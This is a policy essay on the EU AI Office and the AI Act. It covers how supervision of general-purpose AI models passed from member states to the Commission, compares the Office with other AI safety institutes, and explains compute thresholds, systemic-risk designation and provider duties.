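# The EU AI Office as a Precedent for Supranational Oversight of General-Purpose AI Models

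## What the EU AI Office is and how it differs from other AI safety institutes

The EU AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as chatbots and coding assistants. The Commission, the executive body of the European Union, proposes EU laws and in some fields also enforces them against companies directly, without going through the governments of the 27 member states. On 2 December 2026, for example, the Commission sent formal questions to Google, Apple and Meta about apps that produce nude images of real people, under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on online platforms (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026).

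The AI Office works mainly under a different law, the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The Act is a market law that sets conditions for placing AI on the EU market or using it there, and it applies to a company in California on the same terms as one in Paris. It bans some practices outright, sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, imposes transparency duties and has a separate chapter for general-purpose models. Since the same 2 December, it has also banned marketing or using an AI system that generates sexually explicit images of people who have not consented, and a company that breaks this ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new wording, shows that the amended Act excludes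 AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes and, as a rule, research and testing before a model goes on the market.

Most of the AI Act deals with AI systems, meaning finished applications. A general-purpose AI model (GPAI model) is a component of such systems. *Article 3*, as published by the European Commission, defines it as a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many kinds of product. TechRepublic's *What is the EU's AI Office?* gives OpenAI's GPT-4 as an example and notes that the developer may not know all the model's uses. The AI Act uses the term "provider" for the company that develops a model and places it on the market under its own name.

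Some GPAI models carry extra duties because they pose "systemic risk", which the law defines narrowly. The risk must come specifically from high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through whatever others build on the model. Skill at cyberattacks is the obvious current example. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter in which civil society organisations and researchers argue that the newest models, led by Anthropic's Mythos, have acquired dangerous abilities of this kind. A model that can break into software may be able to do so from inside any product that runs on it, so an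 authority that checked products one at a time would not be examining the source of the risk, which is the model itself. Because the definition compares each model with the most advanced ones, a capability that was at the frontier in 2024 need not count as high-impact a few years later.

### A department inside the Commission

The Commission set up the AI Office before the AI Act was law so that preparations could start. The EU's legislators reached political agreement on the Act on 8 December 2023. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) took effect on 21 February, more than five months before the Act did.

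The decision establishing the AI Office made it part of the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT), the European Commission's department for digital policy, rather than a new agency with its own board and budget. The Office was subject to DG CONNECT's annual management plan, and its officials were to come from the department's existing staff.

The AI Act barely treats the AI Office as a separate body. Article 3 defines it as "the Commission's function" of supervising AI and adds that every reference to the AI Office means the Commission. The AI Omnibus, the 2026 regulation that amended the AI Act, did not change this definition. The rule on enforcement, which activeMind.legal reproduces as *Article 88*, gives the Commission exclusive powers over the GPAI chapter and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office, subject to the Commission's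 freedom to organise itself. AI Office staff can therefore investigate a provider, test its model and draft an order, but the order is a Commission decision. The Commission could also move or reorganise the AI Office without asking the European Parliament to change the law.

Accounts of the AI Office often omit that the Commission, not the Office, imposes fines. When the Commission announced the Office's structure in May 2024, the Law Society Gazette's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) described one of the units as imposing sanctions. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, also credits the Office with the power to fine, though the article later explains, correctly, that the Commission does this. The difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants to copy the model, because the Office has only as much independence as the Commission allows.

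The Commission enforces only part of the AI Act. National authorities supervise most AI systems, an arrangement that Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, calls a hybrid model. The AI Omnibus has shifted some supervision to the AI Office. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the Office now has exclusive responsibility for AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying GPAI model, and its authority extends to AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. Exceptions to the exclusive responsibility include systems for law enforcement, border management and the courts.

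The AI Office started with five units. By May 2026, the European Commission's *European AI Office* page listed six, along with a lead scientific adviser, an adviser for international affairs and more than 125 staff. Two units, Regulation and Compliance and AI Safety, do most of the supervising. The other four are Excellence in AI and Robotics, AI Innovation and Policy Coordination, AI for Societal Good, and AI in Health and Life Science. Their names suggest a focus on research, adoption and industrial policy. Agence Europe's more recent *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that fewer than a third of the staff work on AI safety.

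This double task goes back to the founding decision, which charges the AI Office with investigating infringements and also with supporting the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI. The AI Act also aims for both more uptake of AI and a high level of protection, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the formal title of the AI Omnibus, restates these aims. Officials who have to show that European firms are adopting AI have a reason to be lenient with the companies whose models those firms adopt, and the decision places both kinds of work in one department and funds them from one budget line. In defence of this arrangement, officials who work with start-ups and researchers probably know more about the technology than officials who only read compliance files. A real test would come if an order against a provider deprived European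 businesses of a model they relied on.

### What other members of the network may do

The AI Office represents the EU in an international network of government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. The network launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. France therefore takes part both directly and through the EU. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the UK government announced a new name in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The group is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator.

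The network's name no longer includes the word "safety", and its output is about measurement. It completed its first guidance document, which is not binding, around a meeting in Seoul in 2026. According to the UK AI Security Institute's article *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and drawing out a model's full abilities.

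The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as "technical organisations" in its founding statement. That description still fits the British, American and Japanese bodies, which can ask a developer for access to a model, though the developer can refuse. The Korean and European bodies are different.

| Member | Body in the network | What the law allows towards developers |
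|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | No power to compel; tests models by agreement |
| United States | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No power to compel; tests models by agreement |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | No power to compel; works through evaluation methods and guidance |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | The institute has a legal basis for safety assessments. The science ministry can inspect, order corrections, suspend a service and fine up to 30 million won |
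| European Union | AI Office | Carries out the Commission's powers to demand information and evaluate models. The Commission can order changes or withdrawal and fine up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The AI Office has no powers apart from the Commission's, and South Korea has had a binding AI law, the AI Basic Act, since 22 January 2026. The AI Office is therefore not literally the only member of the network with binding powers, although such a table could easily suggest that it is.

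The Korean law is broader than its reputation suggests. It applies to companies that offer "high-impact", generative or "high-performance" AI, according to the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim. Foreign companies above certain thresholds must appoint a representative in the country. The International Trade Administration, the US government's export agency, lists the thresholds as total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $662 million), AI revenue of 10 billion won or a million daily users in Korea. The largest American developers probably meet at least one of these. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) reports that the Ministry of Science and ICT can order the suspension of a service that threatens safety. The division of labour resembles the European one. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* describes an AI Safety Institute that oversees safety assessments,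 while the government remains responsible for sanctions.

The two cases differ in the size and use of their fines. The maximum Korean fine, which also applies to ignoring a corrective order, is about $21,000, so a large developer could defy the ministry at almost no cost unless some other law applied. The European maximum is never lower than €15 million, and Christoph calculates that it would exceed €9 billion for a company the size of Alphabet.

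The Korean ministry has also announced a grace period of at least one year, during which it will defer investigations, corrective orders and fines except in exceptional cases. Unless the ministry has shortened it, the grace period lasts until at least January 2027. *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, a critical commentary from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes official documents in which the ministry says it wants an effect "identical to a regulatory moratorium". By contrast, the Commission sent its first formal requests for information to GPAI providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

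The AI Office differs less from the voluntary institutes in daily practice than on paper. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a European Commission notice on what would change in August 2026, says that the AI Office turns first to technical dialogue with providers and uses its formal powers when dialogue is not enough. It is therefore safer to claim only that, of the five bodies in the table, the AI Office is the only one inside an authority that can bind GPAI providers across many countries, can impose penalties large enough to matter to them, and had started to use its powers by late 2026. The last part of that claim could weaken as soon as Korea's grace period ends.

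### Supranational and intergovernmental bodies

The most important difference for the question of precedent is that the Commission acts for 27 states, while Korea's ministry acts for one. As a supranational body, the Commission can make decisions that bind firms and states directly, without each state's consent to each decision. For example, the French government could not veto a Commission fine on a French GPAI provider.

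An intergovernmental body, such as the network of institutes, acts through its member governments and depends on their continuing consent. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes the change in the network's name and mandate as an agreement among the participating governments. A government that lost interest would not be violating any order.

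The EU combines intergovernmental and supranational oversight. National governments adopted the AI Act in the Council, jointly with the European Parliament. Their representatives form the AI Board, which advises on how to apply the Act, and the governments kept control of national security. But they gave up their say over individual cases against providers of general-purpose AI models. A body with wider membership would have to persuade its members to do the same, including some that might be home to the companies under investigation.

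### What would make the AI Office a precedent

Uuk's newsletter cites reports that the EU is seeking global AI rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and mentions a Canadian proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI. Because of these efforts, it already matters in practice whether the AI Office's record supports the idea that a supranational body can supervise GPAI providers, and how much of its design would carry over to a body with wider membership.

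The Commission's binding powers add little if the UK's voluntary institute obtains by agreement everything the Commission can demand by law. The precedent would gain support if a provider from outside the EU refused a request to hand over information, open a model to testing or change a safeguard, then complied when the Commission required it. The support would be stronger if a member state did not interfere when the Commission acted against one of that state's own companies. Christoph also tests the precedent by whether enforcement yields information that regulators elsewhere can build on.

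Christoph names two signs of failure: paperwork that satisfies the law but reveals little about safety, and talks with providers that end in vague assurances when the Commission could have made commitments binding. A third sign would be providers keeping their best models out of Europe to escape supervision, and a fourth would be a pattern of decisions that favor promoting AI whenever that conflicts with supervising it.

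Even a strong record would not show why the AI Office had succeeded. If providers comply because they cannot afford to lose the EU market, a body with wider membership might do as well or better, since its members could deny providers access to a larger market, provided they all agreed to do so. If providers comply because courts in every member state will enforce a Commission fine, that success would be hard to repeat elsewhere, because the EU built its enforcement system over decades and for other purposes.

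The record is also short because the Commission has held its powers over GPAI providers only since 2 August 2026. A lack of fines in the first months is weak evidence either way. Christoph notes that under the DSA, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the rules taking effect, but that none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

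## How power over AI models moved from the member states to the Commission

Long before anyone was regulating AI, the member states agreed in the EU treaties that a majority of governments, together with the European Parliament, could make laws for the single market. In 2024 they used that procedure to adopt the AI Act, and Article 88 made the Commission alone responsible for supervising GPAI providers. The transfer did not require a separate AI treaty or ratification by national parliaments.

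### The treaty basis and the voting rule

The EU can legislate only where its treaties allow it, and no treaty article covers AI or public safety in general. The legislators relied on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU align national laws so that the single market works. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) gives its reasoning in the recitals, the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law. According to the recitals, some member states had already explored national AI rules, diverging rules could fragment the market, and uniform duties would prevent this. The Act also relies on the treaty article on data protection, but only for certain rules on AI in law enforcement.

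In 2000 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, annulled a directive that banned most tobacco advertising, because Article 114 gives the EU no general power to regulate markets. A law based on it has to remove real or likely obstacles to trade, or distortions of competition. This is why the rules on dangerous model capabilities take the form of conditions for selling in the EU. The Act also prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless it expressly allows them to. A national licence for powerful chatbots, for example, would probably be unlawful.

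The Commission proposes such a law, and the Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, adopt it. According to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*, the Council needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. An abstention counts as a vote against. A blocking minority must include at least four states, so if only three vote against, the law passes even when the other 24 fall short of 65%. The Council adopts about 80% of EU legislation this way.

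France, Germany and Italy together have about 47% of the EU's population, but they cannot block a law on their own. They need a fourth state, which can be as small as Malta.

A member state that is outvoted on an EU law is still bound by it. In April 2019 the Council adopted a directive on online copyright, partly under Article 114, against the votes of six states, including Poland. Poland asked the Court of Justice to annul the directive's most disputed provision and lost in 2022. Two years later it wrote the directive into national law. An outvoted state can win in court, as Germany did in the tobacco case, but it has to persuade judges that the EU lacked the power to act. The AI Act leaves states less room for delay than a directive because it is a regulation, which applies without a national law to carry it out.

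No state was in Poland's position over the AI Act, because the ambassadors of all 27 states endorsed the text on 2 February 2024. European Sources Online dates the formal approval to 13 March in the Parliament and 21 May in the Council. It is unknown how a large state would behave after losing a vote on AI.

### The negotiation of 2023

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models. It sorted AI systems by intended purpose, so that software for screening job applicants was high-risk and a spam filter was not. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so it did not fit this scheme. In December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Council adopted a position that extended some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems and left the details to the Commission. The Parliament went further in its position of 14 June 2023, proposing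 duties for developers of "foundation models", then the usual name for large models on which others build.

Under all of these opening positions, national authorities would have done most of the enforcing, and a European body would have coordinated them. None gave the Commission exclusive power over model developers. Negotiators added central enforcement to the draft only during the autumn 2023 talks, when they were discussing stricter duties for the most powerful models.

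Those talks nearly failed in November. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) revealed an informal paper in which the three largest member states asked for codes of conduct with no sanctions at first. Table.Media's *Berlin, Paris and Rome only want self-commitment for foundation models* (2023) reported that they objected to "untested norms" and wanted the codes for an interim period. Their main argument, quoted by TechInformed, was that the Act should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself, because the risks come from how people apply it.

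This argument has some merit, since a model harms nobody until someone uses it. But a company that builds a product on another firm's model usually cannot inspect or retrain the model, so rules for applications would put the duty on the party least able to meet it. The governments also had industrial reasons, because Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were developing foundation models and had lobbied against strict rules. On 28 November a group of AI experts warned the German government in a letter that an Act that left out foundation models would be a historic failure.

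The three governments conceded more on supervision than their reputation suggests. Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* reports that they proposed a European AI governance body that would draw up guidelines. Under their proposal, developers would publish data sheets giving their models' intended uses and the results of bias studies. Hardly anyone argued for keeping supervision of models at the national level, and the dispute was mainly about whether the duties would be binding.

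The negotiators reached a deal late on 8 December. All GPAI providers would have documentation and copyright duties, though these would be lighter for many open-source models. Only providers of models with systemic risk would also have safety duties. Codes of practice remained as a way for providers to show compliance. The Parliament got binding duties backed by fines. However, Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms that the Commission could use its enforcement powers over GPAI providers, including fines, only from 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties began. This was fairly close to the sanction-free start in the November paper, although the legislators phased in much of the Act and may have had other reasons for the delay.

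President Macron complained within days that the deal went too far, and France withheld its approval until shortly before the ambassadors' vote. Negotiators of a similar transfer of power elsewhere should expect the most resistance from governments with domestic AI developers.

### One enforcer or 27 national authorities

Under Article 88 (reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*), a national authority can ask the Commission to use its powers over a GPAI provider when this is necessary and proportionate. The authority cannot open its own case under the GPAI chapter.

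The main argument for this arrangement comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. Each company that operates across borders deals mainly with one lead authority, in the country of its main EU establishment, which for Google, Meta, Apple and TikTok is Ireland. Other national authorities can object to the lead authority's draft decisions. If the authorities cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit, settles the dispute.

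The system has been slow, and the lead authority has often wanted milder penalties than other authorities. The Austrian privacy group noyb filed complaints against Facebook and Instagram on the day the GDPR began to apply, and the Irish authority reached its final decisions more than four and a half years later, at the end of 2022. The Irish authority also proposed fining WhatsApp at most €50 million, but the fine was €225 million after the Board intervened. In a case about Meta's data transfers to the United States, the Irish authority proposed no fine at all. The Board told it to impose one, and in May 2023 it fined Meta €1.2 billion, a record under the GDPR. In 2025 the EU adopted a further regulation setting deadlines for cross-border cases.

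A similar rule for GPAI models would probably have put Ireland in charge again, because OpenAI and Google also run their European business from Dublin. The French authority would have supervised Mistral, which the French government had just defended in Brussels.

A second argument comes from the AI Act's own history. Member states were late in setting up the national authorities for high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the final text of the AI Omnibus, gives this delay as one reason for postponing the duties on those systems from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Another reason was the late arrival of technical standards, which the national authorities did not cause. Still, if member states had overseen general-purpose models, 27 bodies would have had to recruit from the very few people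 who can evaluate an advanced model, mostly to check the same few models.

A serious weakness of central enforcement is that nobody else can act if the Commission does not. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks while it made changes. No other European regulator had acted so quickly, and the Italian authority could act alone because OpenAI had no EU establishment at the time. A central enforcer can also be slow. The Commission's DSA case against X took two years to produce its first fine, of €120 million.

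The case for a single enforcer still looks stronger for GPAI models. There are few providers, they sell the same model in every member state, and a national authority would gain little from its local presence when a provider's engineers work in California.

### A Commission department or an independent agency

Central enforcement could have gone to a body other than the Commission. In its 2023 position, the Parliament wanted the AI Office to be an independent EU body with its own legal personality, though its tasks would mostly be coordination.

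Lawyers usually explain the choice of the Commission by the Meroni doctrine, which limits what EU institutions may delegate. In the 1950s the High Authority, the Commission's predecessor in the European Coal and Steel Community, let two private-law bodies run a scheme to even out scrap metal prices. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged the charges it had to pay. The Court of Justice ruled in 1958 that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if it can supervise their use, but not wide discretion that amounts to making policy, because this would upset the balance of power the treaties set up between the institutions.

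Some of the work on GPAI models fits within these limits. For example, an agency could demand documents or run tests according to fixed criteria. Deciding whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, or whether to take the model off the market across the EU, involves much more discretion.

But Meroni is a weaker obstacle than it once was. In 2014, in a case brought by the United Kingdom, the Court upheld the power of the European Securities and Markets Authority, an EU agency, to ban certain bets on falling share prices in an emergency. It did so because the law set precise conditions and the courts could review each decision. The Court also confirmed that Article 114 could be the legal basis for such a power. The EU has since used that article to create an anti-money-laundering authority that will directly supervise about 40 financial firms and can fine them. An agency for GPAI models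 would therefore have been legally possible, at least if the legislators had written tighter criteria for the hardest decisions.

Speed was a strong reason not to create a separate agency. The Commission proposed the anti-money-laundering authority in July 2021, and the authority's direct supervision is due to start in 2028. The AI Office started work within three months of the political deal on the AI Act, using staff the Commission already employed.

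Those who call for more independence point out that the Commission also negotiates trade agreements, promotes European industry and needs the goodwill of governments. In September 2025 news agencies reported that the Commission had held back an antitrust fine on Google after its trade commissioner objected. It imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later, so the episode shows both that such pressure exists and that enforcement can survive it. German politicians had called for an independent European competition authority long before this episode. In a case against an American GPAI provider, the commissioners would again have to weigh the evidence while their colleagues were negotiating with Washington.

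An agency would not necessarily be freer from political influence. National authorities often hold the votes on the boards of EU agencies, as they do at the European Securities and Markets Authority, and a similar board for AI would give the member states a say in individual cases again. Commissioners swear not to take instructions from governments, and the Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission. It might be better to keep the decisions in the Commission and protect the technical work, for example by requiring the AI Office to publish its findings on a model before the commissioners decide.

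### What the member states kept

National security remains "the sole responsibility of each Member State" under the Treaty on European Union, and the AI Act could not have changed this. The Act excludes an army's own use of a model, but if the model is also on general sale, its provider still answers to the Commission for the model. In 2020 rulings on surveillance, the Court of Justice also refused to let governments escape EU law merely by invoking national security.

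The exclusion still matters for GPAI models. National intelligence agencies probably know more than the AI Office about how attackers could use a model to break into computer networks. The treaties let a state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. The Commission could therefore have to judge a cyber risk without the best evidence held in Europe.

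National authorities supervise most AI systems and have kept their powers under other EU laws. They can therefore bring a privacy case against the provider of a GPAI model while the Commission examines the same model.

Each member state has one seat on the AI Board. The AI Office attends without a vote and provides the secretariat. The Commission must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion when it assesses a code of practice, but it can disagree. Before the AI Omnibus, the Commission could also make a code generally valid through an implementing act, on which a committee of member-state representatives votes. The Omnibus removed that option on the ground that codes have limited legal effect, so the states lost that formal vote.

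The strongest control the member states still have is collective, through the Council. The Commission can amend some technical parts of the GPAI rules by itself, including the thresholds for systemic risk, but a change takes effect only if neither the Parliament nor the Council objects within three months. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to make such changes. The Council needs a qualified majority to object or revoke, so a single government cannot stop a change. Neither power applies to a decision against a particular provider.

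### How the AI Omnibus widened the AI Office's remit

The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus in November 2025 as a simplification of the AI Act. Its summary of the proposal, in a Council of the EU document, lists centralising oversight in the AI Office alongside reducing paperwork for companies. Dealing with one supervisor instead of several can be simpler for a company, and the change met little resistance in the Parliament. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that a motion to reject the deal failed by 468 votes to 135, with 51 abstentions. The motion came from the Patriots for Europe group, which wanted more simplification. The Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) records the final adoption on 29 June 2026, at a meeting of employment and health ministers. The regulation entered into force on 27 July.

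The original Act had already given the AI Office a role in supervising AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model. The Omnibus made that role exclusive and extended it to systems built by companies in the same corporate group. These changes have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

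| What needs supervising | Supervisor under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| A GPAI model | The Commission, through the AI Office |
| A chatbot from the company or corporate group that developed the model | AI Office |
| AI in a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office |
| A hiring tool that one company builds on another company's model | National authority |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices, or in critical infrastructure, even from the model's own developer | National authority |
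| AI from police forces, border authorities and financial institutions, and AI for the courts, even on a model of their own | National authority |
| AI that an EU institution uses | European Data Protection Supervisor |

The division of supervision depends more on whether one company makes both the model and the system than on the degree of risk. If a model's developer and a start-up each offered a hiring tool built on that model, the AI Office would supervise the developer's tool and a national authority would supervise the start-up's, even if both tools made the same mistakes. The division does prevent parallel investigations in which a provider gives a national authority one account of its chatbot and the Commission a different account of the model inside it.

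Member states can still ask the AI Office to act. If a national authority has good reason to suspect a breach by a company under the Office's exclusive supervision, it can send the Office a reasoned request. The Office then has four months to say whether it will act and, if not, why. The Office must also notify the authority of each market concerned before it bans or withdraws a system.

The AI Office also depends on the member states in practice, because the Commission has no police force of its own. If a company obstructs an inspection, the national authority must help, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission to enter the premises, the judge may check that the measure is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not review whether the inspection is necessary or demand the case file. Only the Court of Justice can rule on whether the AI Office's decision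 is lawful.

The Commission enforces both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, but under the recitals, officials may use information from a case under one law in a case under the other only if the company agrees. This rule on platforms could cause difficulties, because a provider can stop the Commission from using what it has already learned.

The Omnibus changed little for GPAI models. The European Parliament and Council of the EU restate in the recitals that the Commission has exclusive competence under Article 88, and they did not postpone its enforcement powers when they postponed the high-risk duties. The new powers to enter premises and impose daily penalties apply to the supervision of AI systems, and the GPAI chapter has no equivalent. However, many of the same companies are supervised under both sets of rules. The Omnibus limits the use of information collected in inspections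 to the purposes of the AI Act as a whole, which appears to let the AI Office use evidence from an inspection of a chatbot in a case about the model behind it. No court has yet ruled on that reading.

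## Which developers are covered, from what dates, and what the Commission can order

The AI Omnibus did not change the 2024 tests for which developers the GPAI chapter covers. These tests rely heavily on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP is usually a GPAI model. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP also carries systemic risk.

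### From 10^23 operations: general-purpose models

The Act's definition of a GPAI model sets no numerical threshold, and the Commission supplied one only two weeks before the duties began. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn written prompts into images or video. The figure is based on a recital in the Act that treats models with at least a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) as general. Training a model of that size on a large amount of data typically takes about 10^23 FLOP. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy but chose it because it combines model size and the quantity of data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily.

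The consultation draft had set the threshold at 10^22, according to a comparison of the two versions in Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised it because its examples of models below 10^23 came from universities and non-profits that had trained them only for research. Even the higher threshold covers many models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, counted at least 201 above it and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

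Whether a model counts as a GPAI model depends on its capabilities as well as its training compute. A model that can only transcribe speech is excluded even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP. Models trained with less compute still count if they turn out to be broadly capable. The guidelines are not binding. The Commission will base its enforcement on them, but only the Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act, and a provider could ask it to reject the Commission's interpretation.

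According to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company that adapts another company's model becomes a provider itself only if the adaptation significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or risk. The indicative test is whether the adaptation used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot know or estimate the original compute and the original model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the new provider has to document only its own changes.

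This spares thousands of businesses that fine-tune models for their own use. But the test measures the compute used to change a model, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the result is. In 2023 researchers removed the safeguards from the largest Llama 2 chat model on a budget of less than $200. Anyone who did the same to a newer open model would use far less than a third of its training compute, and would normally have no obligations under the GPAI chapter.

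The duties also apply only if the provider places the model on the EU market, whether as a download, through a cloud service or inside its own product. Some internal use also counts. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) exempts a model that a provider builds into a system for purely internal processes only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others, they do not affect people's rights, and the model does not have systemic risk.

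### Above 10^25 operations: presumed systemic risk

Under Article 51, a GPAI model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The European Commission's online text of *Article 51* shows that, on 27 July 2026, models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP were still presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

Two models with published figures show how the presumption works. A typical language model's training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters it uses for each token (a word or part of a word), multiplied by the number of tokens in its training data.

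| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and release | Meta, July 2024 | DeepSeek, December 2024 |
| Parameters in use for each token | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Training data | 15.6 trillion tokens | 14.8 trillion tokens |
| Training compute | about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Compared with 10^25 | 3.8 times the threshold | one-third of the threshold |
| Result | GPAI model, presumed to have systemic risk | GPAI model |

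Meta published the same total for Llama. DeepSeek's model has 671 billion parameters, more than Meta's, but uses only a small part of them at a time, so training it takes much less compute. Yet in DeepSeek's own tests, its base model beat Meta's on most benchmarks. A presumption based on compute would therefore have applied the safety duties to the weaker model.

The threshold can also cover too many models, because the most advanced models improve every year while the threshold stays at 10^25. Llama 3.1 405B is now well behind the frontier but still exceeds it. Article 51 requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The longer the Commission waits, the more providers will have to argue that their models are ordinary.

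California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets a higher threshold than the EU's, at 10^26 FLOP, which would leave out Llama 3.1 405B. It puts its heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Testing what a model can do would measure danger more directly, but it requires a finished model and an agreed method, whereas a developer knows its compute budget before training starts. Compute works reasonably well for deciding which models the authority should look at, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous they are, so the EU needed a way to include dangerous models below its threshold and exclude safer ones above it.

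### Notification, rebuttal and designation

*Article 52* requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities or the provider learns that it will. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so the deadline can pass before the model is finished.

With its notification, the provider can argue that its model exceptionally does not present systemic risks, but it must prove this. The European Commission explains in its FAQ that making this argument does not suspend the extra duties. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when it informs the provider. If it rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so a provider that neglected its safety work while waiting for an answer could have been in breach since then.

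The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, such as DeepSeek-V3, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel. It applies the criteria in an annex to the Act, which include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. In an FAQ on AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by using other software, the Commission notes that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive for designation.

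The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, if it has new and detailed reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of all models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The list matters to outsiders because many leading developers no longer publish the figures needed to work out their training compute.

### What the two classes of provider owe

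Article 53 sets four duties for every GPAI provider, which the European Commission's text of *Article 53* gives in full:

- It keeps technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, including the results of its evaluations, and hands this to the AI Office on request.
- It gives companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act.
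- It has a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to recognise when rightsholders have opted out of having their work mined for data.
- It publishes a summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU under Article 54. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties and the need for a representative, but not from the copyright policy or the public summary. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and distribute it, and must publish the weights (the trained parameters) and information on the model's architecture and use. The European Commission adds that the provider must not charge for the model. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so making Llama 3.1 405B downloadable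 does not relieve Meta of any duty.

None of these duties requires a provider to make its model safe. Article 53 requires the documentation to include evaluation results, but it does not require an evaluation for dangerous abilities. *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu imposes safety duties only on providers of models with systemic risk. These providers must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it do harm. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and misuse.

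Under the GPAI chapter, a developer therefore has safety duties only if its model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP or the Commission designates the model. Otherwise, even a developer just below the threshold has mainly paperwork to complete. A graduated scheme, with a light duty to test for dangerous abilities from, say, 10^24 FLOP, would have made the threshold less important but burdened more small developers.

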